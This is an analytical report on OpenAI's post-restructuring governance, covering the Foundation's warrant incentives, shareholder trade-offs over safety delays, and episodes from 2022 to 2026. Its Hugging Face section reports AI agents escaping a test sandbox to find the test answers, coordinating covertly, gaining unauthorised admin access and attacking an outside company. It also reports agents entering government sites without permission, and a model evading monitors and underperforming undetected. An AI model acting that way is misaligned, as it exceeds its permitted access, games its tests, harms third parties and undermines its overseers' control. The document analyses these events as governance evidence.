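In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) calls the target a "valuation milestone", but selling new shares can raise a company's valuation without raising its share price. OpenAI's valuation rose from $500 billion in October 2025 to $1.25 trillion in November 2026, a factor of 2.5. Because OpenAI issued new shares over that period, its share price rose less, by a factor of roughly 2.1 to 2.3.

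A tenfold rise over 15 years requires growth of about 16.6% a year. After the rapid rise in the first year, the price needs to grow only about 11% to 12% a year to pass the threshold by October 2040. That rate is still hard to sustain for 14 years, but passing the threshold is much more plausible than it looked at the restructuring.

### What a lost year does to the warrant

Suppose OpenAI's share price grows by 20% a year from October 2025. After 15 years it is 15.4 times the original price. If the company loses one year of growth and never makes it up, the final price is only 12.8 times the original, which is 17% lower. The warrant pays only for the part of the price above ten times the original. That part shrinks from 5.4 to 2.8 times the original price, so the warrant's payoff falls by 47%.

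The loss is most severe when the final price is close to the threshold:

| Growth per year | Final price with 15 years of growth | Final price with 14 years of growth | Loss on shares | Loss on warrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 8.1 times | 7.1 times | 13% | pays nothing either way |
| 17% | 10.5 times | 9.0 times | 15% | 100% |
| 20% | 15.4 times | 12.8 times | 17% | 47% |
| 25% | 28.4 times | 22.7 times | 20% | 31% |
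| 30% | 51.2 times | 39.4 times | 23% | 29% |

These losses are smaller after accounting for the price rise since the restructuring. If OpenAI's share price grew 20% a year from about 2.2 times the original price in November 2026, it would reach about 28 times the original by October 2040. Losing a year of growth would then reduce the warrant's payoff by about 26%.

Few delays would set growth back a full year. In the 20% growth case, if a three-month postponement set growth back by three months, the shares would lose 4.5% of their value and the warrant 13%. If OpenAI caught up before October 2040, neither would have lost any value by then, since only the final price counts.

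How much this matters to the Foundation depends on how many shares its warrant covers. That number is undisclosed, but the Foundation's tax return allows a rough estimate. The return valued the Foundation's rights to further shares, presumably the warrant, at $26.8 billion. The Black-Scholes formula, a standard method for valuing a right to buy shares later, relates this value to the time left, the interest rate and how much the share price fluctuates from year to year. With an interest rate of 4.5% and annual fluctuations of 40% to 60%, the warrant would cover roughly 10% to 22% of the company's shares. OpenAI's accountants may have made other assumptions, so only the order of magnitude is reliable.

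At 15%, for example, the warrant would pay about $406 billion in the 20% case, and the Foundation's original 26% stake would be worth about $2 trillion if OpenAI issued no new shares. Losing a year would reduce their combined value by 22%, compared with 17% for the shares alone. The warrant therefore increases the Foundation's loss from a delay, but most of that loss comes from its ordinary shares.

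### The dispute over the warrant

Not For Private Gain objects that the tenfold threshold and the 15-year limit give the Foundation a reason to favour speed when caution might serve the public better. It warns that this could bias the Safety and Security Committee's decisions about releasing models. For example, a member who wanted the Foundation to have more money for medical research would have a well-intentioned reason to approve a risky model.

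OpenAI argues that the warrant gives the Foundation a larger share of any very great success, and that the warrant and the Foundation's shares together could make it "the single largest long-term beneficiary" of that success. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company, while OpenAI pointed to the additional shares the Foundation could receive. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Mowshowitz complained that outsiders could not tell how much "significant" additional equity meant.

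OpenAI's claim that the Foundation would be the largest beneficiary depends on the warrant, because Microsoft's ordinary stake is slightly larger than the Foundation's. If the warrant covers 15% of the shares, the Foundation would overtake Microsoft once the share price reached about 10.7 times its original level. Below ten times, Microsoft would stay ahead unless it sold shares.

Not For Private Gain is right about the direction of the incentive. But the warrant's long term weakens it, since OpenAI would have about 13 years to recover from a delay in 2027. The incentive would grow stronger in the late 2030s, particularly if the share price was then close to ten times its original level. A three-month delay in 2039 could decide whether the Foundation received anything from the warrant. OpenAI could have avoided most of this problem by giving the warrant no expiry date, so that the Foundation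 would still be paid eventually if OpenAI grew more slowly.

The charity's directors cannot keep the warrant's payoff, so the warrant does not tempt them the way stock options can tempt executives. It would instead influence them through their wish to give the Foundation more to spend.

### A delay that prevents an accident

The delays considered so far have brought no benefit. A safety delay is worthwhile only if it reduces some danger, and an accident could also lower OpenAI's value. The following example uses invented numbers.

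Delaying a release would reduce OpenAI Group's value, *V*, by 2%, but the extra testing would cut the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point, for example from 3% to 2%. Such an accident would halve the company's value and cause harm *H* to people outside it.

The delay costs shareholders 0.02*V* and saves them an expected 0.005*V* by removing a 1% chance of losing 0.5*V*, so their net loss is 0.015*V*. A holder that considers only the value of its shares therefore refuses the delay, whether it owns 1% of the company or all of it. The testing would have to cut the chance of an accident by four percentage points for such a holder to break even.

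A holder with 26% that also counts the outside harm weighs its part of the shareholders' loss, 0.26 × 0.015*V*, or 0.0039*V*, against the expected harm the delay prevents, 0.01*H*. It accepts the delay when *H* is greater than 0.39*V*, which is $488 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. At the Foundation's mid-2026 stake of about 24%, the threshold falls to 0.36*V*, or $450 billion.

| What the decision-maker counts | When it accepts the delay | At *V* = $1.25 trillion |
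|---|---|---|
| Its shares only, whatever the stake | never | never |
| A 26% stake and outside harm | *H* above 0.39*V* | $488 billion |
| A 24% stake and outside harm | *H* above 0.36*V* | $450 billion |
| All shareholders' losses and outside harm | *H* above 1.5*V* | $1.9 trillion |
| Outside harm only | any *H* above zero | any harm |

In the fourth row, a holder with a quarter of the company accepts some delays that someone counting everyone's losses would reject, because other shareholders bear three-quarters of the losses and the holder ignores their losses. Dilution lowers the threshold further. None of these rows includes the benefits that users miss while they wait for the model, which could be large if, for instance, it speeds up medical research. Including those benefits would raise every threshold except the first.

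The example also gives a dollar of the Foundation's wealth the same weight as a dollar of harm to the public. The Foundation grants well under 1% of its assets a year, so an extra few billion dollars may do no good for decades. If its directors thought a dollar of extra wealth did only a tenth as much good as preventing a dollar of harm now, the crossing point for a 24% stake would fall from $450 billion to $45 billion.

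The mission-only rule may bar directors from considering the value of the Foundation's shares, because the Foundation is a shareholder. Directors who followed the rule strictly would weigh the outside harm only against other effects on the mission, such as the benefits lost by waiting.

### How concentration and the warrant change the calculation

The Foundation's dependence on one company can also be a reason to accept a delay. A 2% loss would barely affect its work, but losing half of its assets could end whole programmes. A common model of such caution assumes that every halving of an organisation's wealth does it equal damage. On that assumption, the Foundation would accept the example's delay for the sake of its shares alone if the testing cut the chance of an accident by 2.9 percentage points, whereas a holder indifferent to risk would need a cut of four points. Microsoft would need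 a cut of about 3.9 points, because halving OpenAI's value would reduce Microsoft's own value by only 4%.

The warrant, by contrast, makes the Foundation less willing to delay, because the payoff cannot fall below zero. Suppose OpenAI's share price is heading for 15.4 times its original level. If an accident halved that to 7.7 times, the warrant would pay nothing. It would also pay nothing at 9.9 times, so the Foundation loses no more on the warrant from a terrible accident than from a moderate one. If we leave out the caution just described and assume the warrant covers 15% of the shares, the cut in risk needed to justify a delay rises from four percentage points to about 4.5. It would be about six if the price were heading only just past the threshold.

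The weight a holder gives to outside harm matters much more than these effects. In the original example, the testing cuts the risk by one point. With or without a warrant, a holder that considered only money would therefore refuse the delay, while one that gave full weight to a trillion dollars of outside harm would accept it.

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to its customers and uses them in its own products, so an accident could also expose it to lawsuits, cancelled contracts and tighter regulation. If the accident would cost Microsoft *M* on top of its loss on the shares, it should accept the delay when *M* is greater than 0.375*V*. That threshold is about $469 billion, or 12% of Microsoft's market value in November 2026. A data leak from a single product would cost far less, but an accident that led large companies or governments to stop buying AI services from Microsoft might cost that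 much.

### When the two holders' interests coincide and diverge

The table assumes that the Foundation pursues both its mission and the value of its assets, and that Microsoft considers only its own finances.

| Case | Foundation | Microsoft | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers wait for the model | Small loss on shares | Small loss on shares, later revenue share | Coincide |
| Customers move to Google or another outside supplier | Larger loss on shares | Larger loss on shares | Coincide |
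| Customers move to Microsoft's own models | Loss on shares | Gain if it wins more than 25% to 40% of the lost sales | Diverge |
| A long delay leaves OpenAI unable to raise money | Loses much of its wealth | Loses share value and its largest known AI customer | Coincide |
| The delay prevents an accident that would cost shareholders more than the delay | Gain for the mission and the shares | Gain on shares | Coincide |
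| The delay costs shareholders more than it saves them, but prevents great harm to the public | Gain for the mission, loss on shares | Loss, unless the accident would also badly damage its own business | Usually diverge |
| Sales move from late 2030 to 2031 with the revenue share still below its cap | Gain, because OpenAI keeps the 20% | Loses revenue share | Diverge |
| A model slips from late 2032 to 2033 | Loss from the delay, possible gain from a new licence fee | Would need a new licence to use the model | May diverge |
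| A delay shortly before October 2040, with the share price near ten times its original level | Could lose the whole warrant payoff | Loss on shares, but less dilution from the warrant | Partly diverge |

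## What have the two done when safety and speed conflicted?

Most safety delays would cost Microsoft a little money, while the Foundation has a duty to accept delays that serve the mission. Several decisions between 2022 and late 2026 tested these interests. OpenAI has published a good deal about its own part in those decisions, less about the Foundation's, and almost nothing about Microsoft's.

### The Bing test in India

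In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of the unreleased GPT-4 on some Bing users in India. It did not have the approval of the Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review OpenAI's most capable models before their public release.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, described the test to a jury in May 2026 during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman and Microsoft. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she objected because OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", though she did not think the model itself posed a huge risk. When The New York Times reported on the test in June 2024, Microsoft first denied having used GPT-4 and later confirmed it.

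TechCrunch describes the board as OpenAI's, while Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Altman, *The Optimist*, describes it as a joint board of OpenAI and Microsoft. If Hagey is right, Microsoft skipped a review that it had agreed to help run.

Microsoft could start the test because it already had the model and owned the search engine. The nonprofit's directors could have objected, but they did not know about the test. Hagey reports that they found out when an employee stopped one of them after a six-hour board meeting, during which neither Altman nor OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had mentioned it.

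OpenAI's managers did not always follow the review process either. Hagey reports that in 2023 Altman told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that the company's lawyers had exempted another model, GPT-4 Turbo, from the board's review. Murati asked OpenAI's top lawyer, who could not confirm it. Microsoft does not appear to have been involved.

The Indian test was small, so it is weak evidence that Microsoft would knowingly release a dangerous model. It is better evidence that the controls had a gap, because a safety review at OpenAI does little good if a licensee can use the model first. Microsoft's current licence may leave the same gap for OpenAI's unreleased models.

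### The removal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss him, testified in 2026 that the board acted on a pattern of behaviour rather than a single incident. Lopatto (2026), covering the trial for The Verge, reports that Toner learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little, and she concluded that Altman was not motivated to help it oversee the company.

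Emmett Shear, the board's choice as interim chief executive, denied that the board had dismissed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. The broader dispute was over whether the directors could rely on what Altman told them. They needed reliable information to judge whether OpenAI was moving too fast, and the Bing and GPT-4 Turbo episodes had given them reason to doubt they were getting it.

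Microsoft had no vote on the decision and received little notice of it. Within three days it had hired Altman and Brockman to run a new research team, and it offered jobs to the rest of OpenAI's staff. On 20 November, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, helped negotiate Altman's return, which OpenAI announced on the night of 21 November. *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023) reproduces a message in which Altman wrote that he was returning "with the new board and w satya's support".

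Nadella also wanted to change how OpenAI was run. He said "surprises are bad" while Altman's future was still unsettled (Jones, 2023, *Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*). Microsoft sought a seat on the nonprofit's board but got only a non-voting observer. Only one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on the new board.

The nonprofit's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the staff stay. Microsoft could offer them jobs, and it had a licence to OpenAI's technology and the computing power to keep developing it. Nadella told New York magazine that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all the IP rights and all the capability".

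Nadella defended the remark on the witness stand in 2026 as an attempt to calm people worried about Altman's dismissal, according to American Bazaar. That is plausible, since Microsoft's customers had good reason to worry about products built on OpenAI's models. But the remark could reassure them only if Microsoft could carry on without OpenAI, and that ability also made its job offer a credible threat to the board.

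Nadella also told the jury, when explaining the dismissal, "There may have been some jealousy coming through," according to Windows Central. Toner's account deserves more weight because she took part in the board's discussions and he did not.

There is no sign that Microsoft asked OpenAI to release anything sooner or to drop a safety measure during those five days. It wanted to keep a supplier running under a chief executive it trusted. The employees also had a financial reason to oppose the dismissal, which threatened a sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Even so, Microsoft's offer helped reverse the strongest action the nonprofit's board had taken against OpenAI's management, and most of the directors behind it lost their seats.

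Microsoft would find it harder to do the same now. Employees own about 25% of OpenAI Group by one March 2026 estimate, which would make their shares worth more than $300 billion at the company's latest valuation. Those who left would risk losing much of that value, and even Microsoft could not easily replace it. OpenAI also buys computing from Amazon and Google, so it depends less on Microsoft than it did in 2023.

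### The outcome of Musk v. Altman

Much of this evidence became public because Musk claimed that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose with Microsoft's help. Altman denied that the two companies had tried to "steal a charity" and argued that OpenAI could not have raised the money it needed without a for-profit structure (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026).

One day of the trial focused on whether OpenAI was living up to its mission. Piedmont Exedra reports that Campbell and two others, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman and an expert on nonprofit governance, suggested that it was not. OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to concede that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's AI company, xAI.

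The trial was not going to settle how OpenAI should balance safety and speed. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Witnesses therefore discussed releases and reviews mainly when these were relevant to whether OpenAI had kept its promises as a charity.

Musk sought tens of billions of dollars in damages, the reversal of the 2025 restructuring, and the removal of Altman and Brockman from their posts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. By the autumn of 2026, the restructuring still stood, Altman and Brockman were still running OpenAI, the Foundation still controlled it, and Microsoft still held its shares.

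### Two formal delays

The best evidence on whether the Foundation has put safety ahead of speed comes from an interview with Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. In November 2025, he would not say whether the committee had ever used its power to delay a model (Fortune, 2025).

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay", according to the transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain. He said that on many other occasions its questions or requests for more data had held up a model before the final review. He also said that OpenAI had not pushed back.

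Kolter spoke from direct knowledge and could have been prosecuted for a false answer. But he did not tell the court which models were delayed, for how long, or what dangers had worried the committee. The committee's requests may have delayed OpenAI by months or only a few days.

OpenAI formed the committee in 2024, so one or both delays could have come before the restructuring, when the nonprofit did not yet own a quarter of the company. Any delay from that period would be weak evidence of how the Foundation behaves as a large shareholder. Kolter said in 2025 that the agreements with the attorneys general largely confirmed powers the committee already had.

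The lack of pushback may mean that OpenAI's managers accepted that the committee had the final say, or that its requests were modest enough for them to agree anyway. The committee's power to halt a release matters most when management disagrees, and Kolter described no such case.

Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the Foundation and OpenAI Group, described the nonprofit differently in court. Asked whether it had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he said the for-profit company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain points out that this omits the Foundation's duty to oversee the company's safety decisions. Taylor was answering a question about research, so he may not have meant to describe the committee's role. Kolter told the court that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety, according to Lopatto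 and Field (2026).

There is no public evidence that Microsoft knew about either delay when it happened, or that it supported or opposed them.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks when some of them broke out of the test environment and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the models were looking for the answers to the test. They included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, and a more capable research model that it never intended to release.

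The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and around 700 took part in the attack. The table lists the main decisions before and after the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents are using an unauthorised message board inside OpenAI |
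| 27 June | OpenAI's responders trace suspicious activity to the cyberattack tests, but advise that stopping them is not required |
| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server, which OpenAI then repairs |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses that someone has attacked its systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 7 August | OpenAI slows work on its next model, Astra, because of its possible hacking abilities |
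| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some training and says its largest planned run is still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts that run |
| 1 September | OpenAI gives Astra its highest risk rating for cyberattacks |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra |

Twice before the attack, OpenAI's employees had a reason to stop the tests but decided to continue. Stopping would have delayed research, but not a finished product. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI could have foreseen and prevented the attack, and later evidence supports this view. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. OpenAI admitted that its usual monitoring of the models' reasoning did not run on these tests.

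The restructuring gave the Foundation strong powers over safety, but the people who made these decisions may never have told it about them. The rule that safety decisions must serve only the mission applies to OpenAI Group's directors, so it has little effect on an engineer who decides at the weekend that a test can continue, unless someone reports the problem to the directors or the committee. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

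OpenAI's first account of how it discovered the attack also omitted a reported delay. It wrote on 21 July that its own security team had noticed the unusual activity. Not For Private Gain, citing Reuters, says that OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were behind the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face had made it public. Both could be true if the security team saw the activity without connecting it to Hugging Face. Either way, the Foundation could not have reacted to the attack itself until OpenAI understood what had happened.

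The committee was involved afterwards. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI was conducting a review with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". OpenAI also announced new controls that would slow its research, and said it was regularly briefing the committee on the controls and their effects. These statements are the clearest public sign that the Foundation was involved in any safety decision of 2026. They show that OpenAI told the committee about the slowdown, but they don't establish that the committee asked for it.

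Other AI executives publicly demanded more details, and Senator Josh Hawley later opened an investigation. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" because researchers had not done more once they knew agents were out of control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware may have raised the matter in their regular private meetings with OpenAI.

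OpenAI's announcement did not mention Microsoft, which has no known role in the tests. There is no public evidence of what Microsoft said to OpenAI about the incident.

### The training pause

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. For the latest models it planned to release, it then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. OpenAI had reason to pause training as well as testing because its investigation found that training might have reinforced the behaviour behind the attack.

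OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run for longer. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring a model added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run it. Microsoft might recover a little of its loss from such delays if OpenAI bought some of the extra computing from Azure.

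In August, OpenAI concluded in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for managing dangerous abilities, a model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI slowed Astra's development until it had better safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the White House voluntarily, and suggests that no leading AI company had previously slowed one of its own models over such concerns.

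OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the large run OpenAI restarted on 28 August was for future versions of Astra, not the one it released six days later. OpenAI restarted the run after setting new safety and security requirements, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

The pause was more than a public relations exercise, because OpenAI gave up research time and computing power. But OpenAI acted after an embarrassing attack that had drawn politicians' attention, and its own rules already required stronger safeguards for a model like Astra. The pause is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if only its own staff knew about a danger. It is even weaker evidence about the Foundation, whose board has not said publicly whether it ordered, approved or only heard about the pause and the restart.

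Neither shareholder had a strong financial reason to fight a four-week delay to Astra, because its loss would have been small compared with its stake. If the model brings in $10 billion a year and customers waited, OpenAI would lose about $770 million of sales. On the assumptions used earlier for lost sales, that would cost the Foundation about $150 million to $185 million and Microsoft about $190 million to $310 million.

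### The release of Astra

OpenAI published evidence that Astra was safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in several respects. In tests where users tried to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for hacking help, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Sol tried this in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

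But OpenAI had also made it harder to check what the model was doing. *Safety overview* (2026), which OpenAI published on the day of the release, states that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. Astra could perform badly on purpose without being detected when testers told it to, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors during sabotage that testers had requested. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding coded messages in its reasoning.

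These findings make the good results somewhat less reassuring, since a model that can hide its intentions could behave well only during tests. OpenAI had no evidence that Astra was doing this, and it added monitoring whenever the released model is used with tools. Not For Private Gain had raised a related concern before the release, citing a press report that OpenAI had used a technique that made Astra smarter and cheaper to run but harder to monitor. If the report is right, OpenAI knowingly gave up some safety for a better product.

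Not For Private Gain also objected to how OpenAI applied its own rules. The Preparedness Framework was supposed to set out safeguards for critical models before OpenAI developed one. OpenAI instead worked them out while preparing Astra for release, and promised to update the framework later. A standard set in advance is harder to relax under commercial pressure than one chosen when a product is nearly ready, though OpenAI could answer that the safeguards matter more than the document they appear in.

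The Safety and Security Committee could have stopped Astra's release. It probably reviewed the model, because overseeing releases is its job and OpenAI had promised to give it the findings from the Hugging Face incident. But OpenAI's announcements of 18 August, 1 September and 3 September do not mention the committee, so the public cannot tell whether its members approved the release, attached conditions or had doubts about the model's reduced transparency.

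Microsoft does not appear in those three announcements either, and there is no public evidence that it pressed for an earlier release or a longer delay. It did benefit commercially. When OpenAI launched Astra, it said customers would be able to buy it through Microsoft Azure, Amazon's cloud and OpenAI's own service.

### The second pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

A week after the release, Altman raised the possibility of slowing down again, telling employees that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its competitors (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, citing Bloomberg). Former researchers had been issuing public warnings, and some employees had resigned. OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A pause in training could have freed some of that capacity for customers,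 although nothing suggests that this was Altman's reason.

In late September OpenAI paused training without waiting for an agreement with its competitors. The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) links the decision to growing reports of AI agents acting outside their instructions. OpenAI had just disclosed cases of its agents entering government websites without permission. It said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

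On 28 September, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (NPR, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance this persistence against the risk that the model would act without permission.

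This is better evidence of restraint than the summer pause. GPT-6.1 Astra had not caused a public accident, and OpenAI was planning to raise $30 billion from investors that month. Altman had also ruled out a stock market listing in 2026, citing safety. But politicians and the press were watching closely, and Brockman was due to attend a White House event the day after the announcement. Releasing the model might have done OpenAI serious political damage if something had gone wrong.

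Jain's explanation suggests that OpenAI's researchers and managers made this decision. If so, the committee did not need to use its power to halt a release. Kolter testified four months earlier, so his testimony cannot settle the question. As with the summer pause, there is no public evidence that Microsoft tried to influence the decision.

### Microsoft's public position on slowing down

Microsoft's executives have discussed the pace of AI in general. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development. Nadella replied by supporting deliberate pacing and stronger safeguards, according to Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity*. He also wanted more people to have access to AI and did not want a few companies to decide how to govern it. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Backs AI Evaluators Amid ‘Slowdown’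 Debate* (2026) reports that he supported giving outside evaluators a role.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's own AI development, said in the same month that "now's the time" for the leading companies to coordinate on safety. To him this meant telling third parties how capable their models are (Herrera, *Microsoft AI chief*, 2026). In October Nadella went further and called for an "emergency brake" on advanced AI. He said that organisations using advanced models should not rely only on their makers' assurances (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI*, 2026).

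These statements make it harder to portray Microsoft as an investor that always wants OpenAI to move faster. They also suit its business. Microsoft's own models are behind OpenAI's best, so a slowdown among the leading developers would give it time to catch up. It also sells models from many companies, and more outside testing would help it choose between them and reassure its customers. Nadella may also be sincerely worried, but his public remarks are not enough to distinguish the two motives, because both would lead him to support the same policy.

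Nadella has been less sympathetic when a safety measure affects what customers can do. In the summer of 2026 he criticised Anthropic for blocking some requests to its Fable model and sending others to older versions. "It doesn't make sense," he said, according to NeuronFeed. Microsoft sells access to Anthropic's models and invests in the company, so it has a commercial interest in fewer refusals. Someone can support an emergency brake and still think a developer's everyday restrictions are too strict. A single complaint about Anthropic is weak evidence of what Nadella would tell OpenAI in private if its safety committee delayed a model that Microsoft was waiting to sell.

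## What do other companies controlled by foundations show?

OpenAI's present structure is barely a year old, but foundations in Northern Europe have controlled large companies for more than a century. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that some observers have compared the OpenAI Foundation with one of them, the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark.

### How foundation ownership works

A foundation-owned company usually begins when a founder, late in life, gives a controlling block of shares to a new nonprofit instead of selling it or leaving it to heirs. In Denmark the gift is irrevocable. The nonprofit, known as an industrial or enterprise foundation, has no owners, and its directors generally choose their own successors. A typical charter requires the foundation to support the company first and then give surplus profits to charity.

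*The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) reports that foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping company Maersk. The foundations' directors receive a fixed fee, on average a little over $13,000 a year, and no shares or options. The only outsider who can remove them is a regulator, in cases of gross misconduct. These companies have been about as profitable as other Danish companies, although standard economic theory predicts that they will be badly run because nobody in charge gets richer by running them well.

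Most of the foundations that Hansmann and Thomsen studied owned all of their company's shares. Denmark's largest foundation-owned companies are publicly traded, so they also have outside investors. A foundation can keep control of such a company by holding a class of shares with extra votes while other investors provide much of the capital.

### Novo Nordisk's new board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) reports holding more than 25% of the shares and more than 70% of the votes in Novo Nordisk, which makes the diabetes drug Ozempic and the weight-loss drug Wegovy. If it held exactly those percentages, the other shareholders would have 75% of the shares and 30% of the votes, so the foundation would have, on average, seven times as many votes per share as they did.

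The Danish foundation used those votes in late 2025. Novo Nordisk had recently replaced its chief executive, and its share price had fallen, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Novo Nordisk Board Shakeup After Governance Dispute with Foundation*. The board, chaired by Helge Lund, proposed adding some new skills while keeping some continuity. The foundation wanted to replace more directors, and to do it before the annual meeting in March.

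On 21 October, Lund and six other directors announced that they would leave (Novo Nordisk, 2025). Five board members stayed, four of them elected by employees. At a special meeting on 14 November, shareholders elected the foundation's candidates. The new chair was Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of the company who also chairs the foundation.

Some investors objected. ISS, which advises shareholders on how to vote, recommended abstaining because of "limited transparency and accountability to minority shareholders", according to Asianet Newsable, and the California teachers' pension fund opposed Sørensen's appointment. Norway's sovereign wealth fund said it would abstain but gave no reason, Reuters (2025) reported. The fund was Novo Nordisk's third-largest shareholder, with a 1.79% stake worth $5.5 billion in June 2025. By the percentages above, that stake carried about 0.7%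 of the votes.

The critics had a reasonable point about accountability, because a company's chair normally answers to its owners, and Sørensen now answered mainly to a foundation whose board he led. The foundation said he would stay for only two or three years, to support the new chief executive's plans and find a permanent successor. He was still chair at the annual meeting in March 2026, where he said the coming year would "test our determination and capabilities" (Novo Nordisk (2026)).

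A foundation with about a quarter of the capital can therefore replace most of a company's board over other investors' objections. The OpenAI Foundation has similar power through its Class N shares. But the Novo Nordisk dispute was about business performance. Both sides wanted the company to grow again, and the foundation stood to gain if its candidates did better. If the OpenAI Foundation replaced directors to slow down releases, it would probably reduce the value of its own shares.

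The Novo Nordisk Foundation has also resisted commercial pressure. In the 1990s and 2000s, the company was falling behind competitors in diabetes drugs and considered merging with several of them, including Bayer and Johnson & Johnson. Eldar and Ørberg's *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* describes how the foundation refused to give up control without clear evidence that a sale would leave it much better off. The company instead kept working on the type of drug that led to Ozempic, while Roche and Eli Lilly abandoned similar projects because of side effects.

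Eldar and Ørberg attribute that gamble mainly to the foundation's interest in long-term income. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, made the opposite choice for a similar reason. All its wealth had been in one drug company, Wellcome, and it decided that a diversified portfolio would support its grants better, so it sold its remaining shares to Glaxo in 1995. Both charities made patient, independent decisions about how to fund their work, but neither had to choose between its income and the safety of a product.

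### Distance between the two boards

Hansmann and Thomsen wanted to know why some foundations' companies do better than others. They collected data on 110 Danish companies for 2003 to 2008. In each one, the foundation had more than half of the votes. They then measured how separate the foundation was from the company, which an earlier version of the research, *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, called "managerial distance". The 2018 version uses an index that gives one point for each of these features:

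- no more than two people sit on both boards
- outside investors own some of the company's shares, which are not listed
- the company's shares are listed on a stock exchange
- the foundation owns more than one company
- the foundation and the company have different addresses
- the foundation's charter gives it a general charitable purpose

The maximum score is five, because a company's outside shares cannot be both listed and unlisted. The average was 2.1.

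Each extra point was associated with a return on assets about 1.1 percentage points higher, a large difference given that the average company earned only 5%. Companies that shared no more than two directors with their foundation earned 6.4%, compared with 3.8% for the rest. Returns were highest when one or two people, rather than none, sat on both boards, perhaps because they kept the foundation informed without dominating it.

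Hansmann and Thomsen offer two explanations. A separate board may find it easier to resist the company's managers, or its members may think more like owners. The first explanation has some support in the data. Each extra point on the index multiplied the odds of a company changing its chief executive in a given year by about 1.6, and the link was stronger when profits were low.

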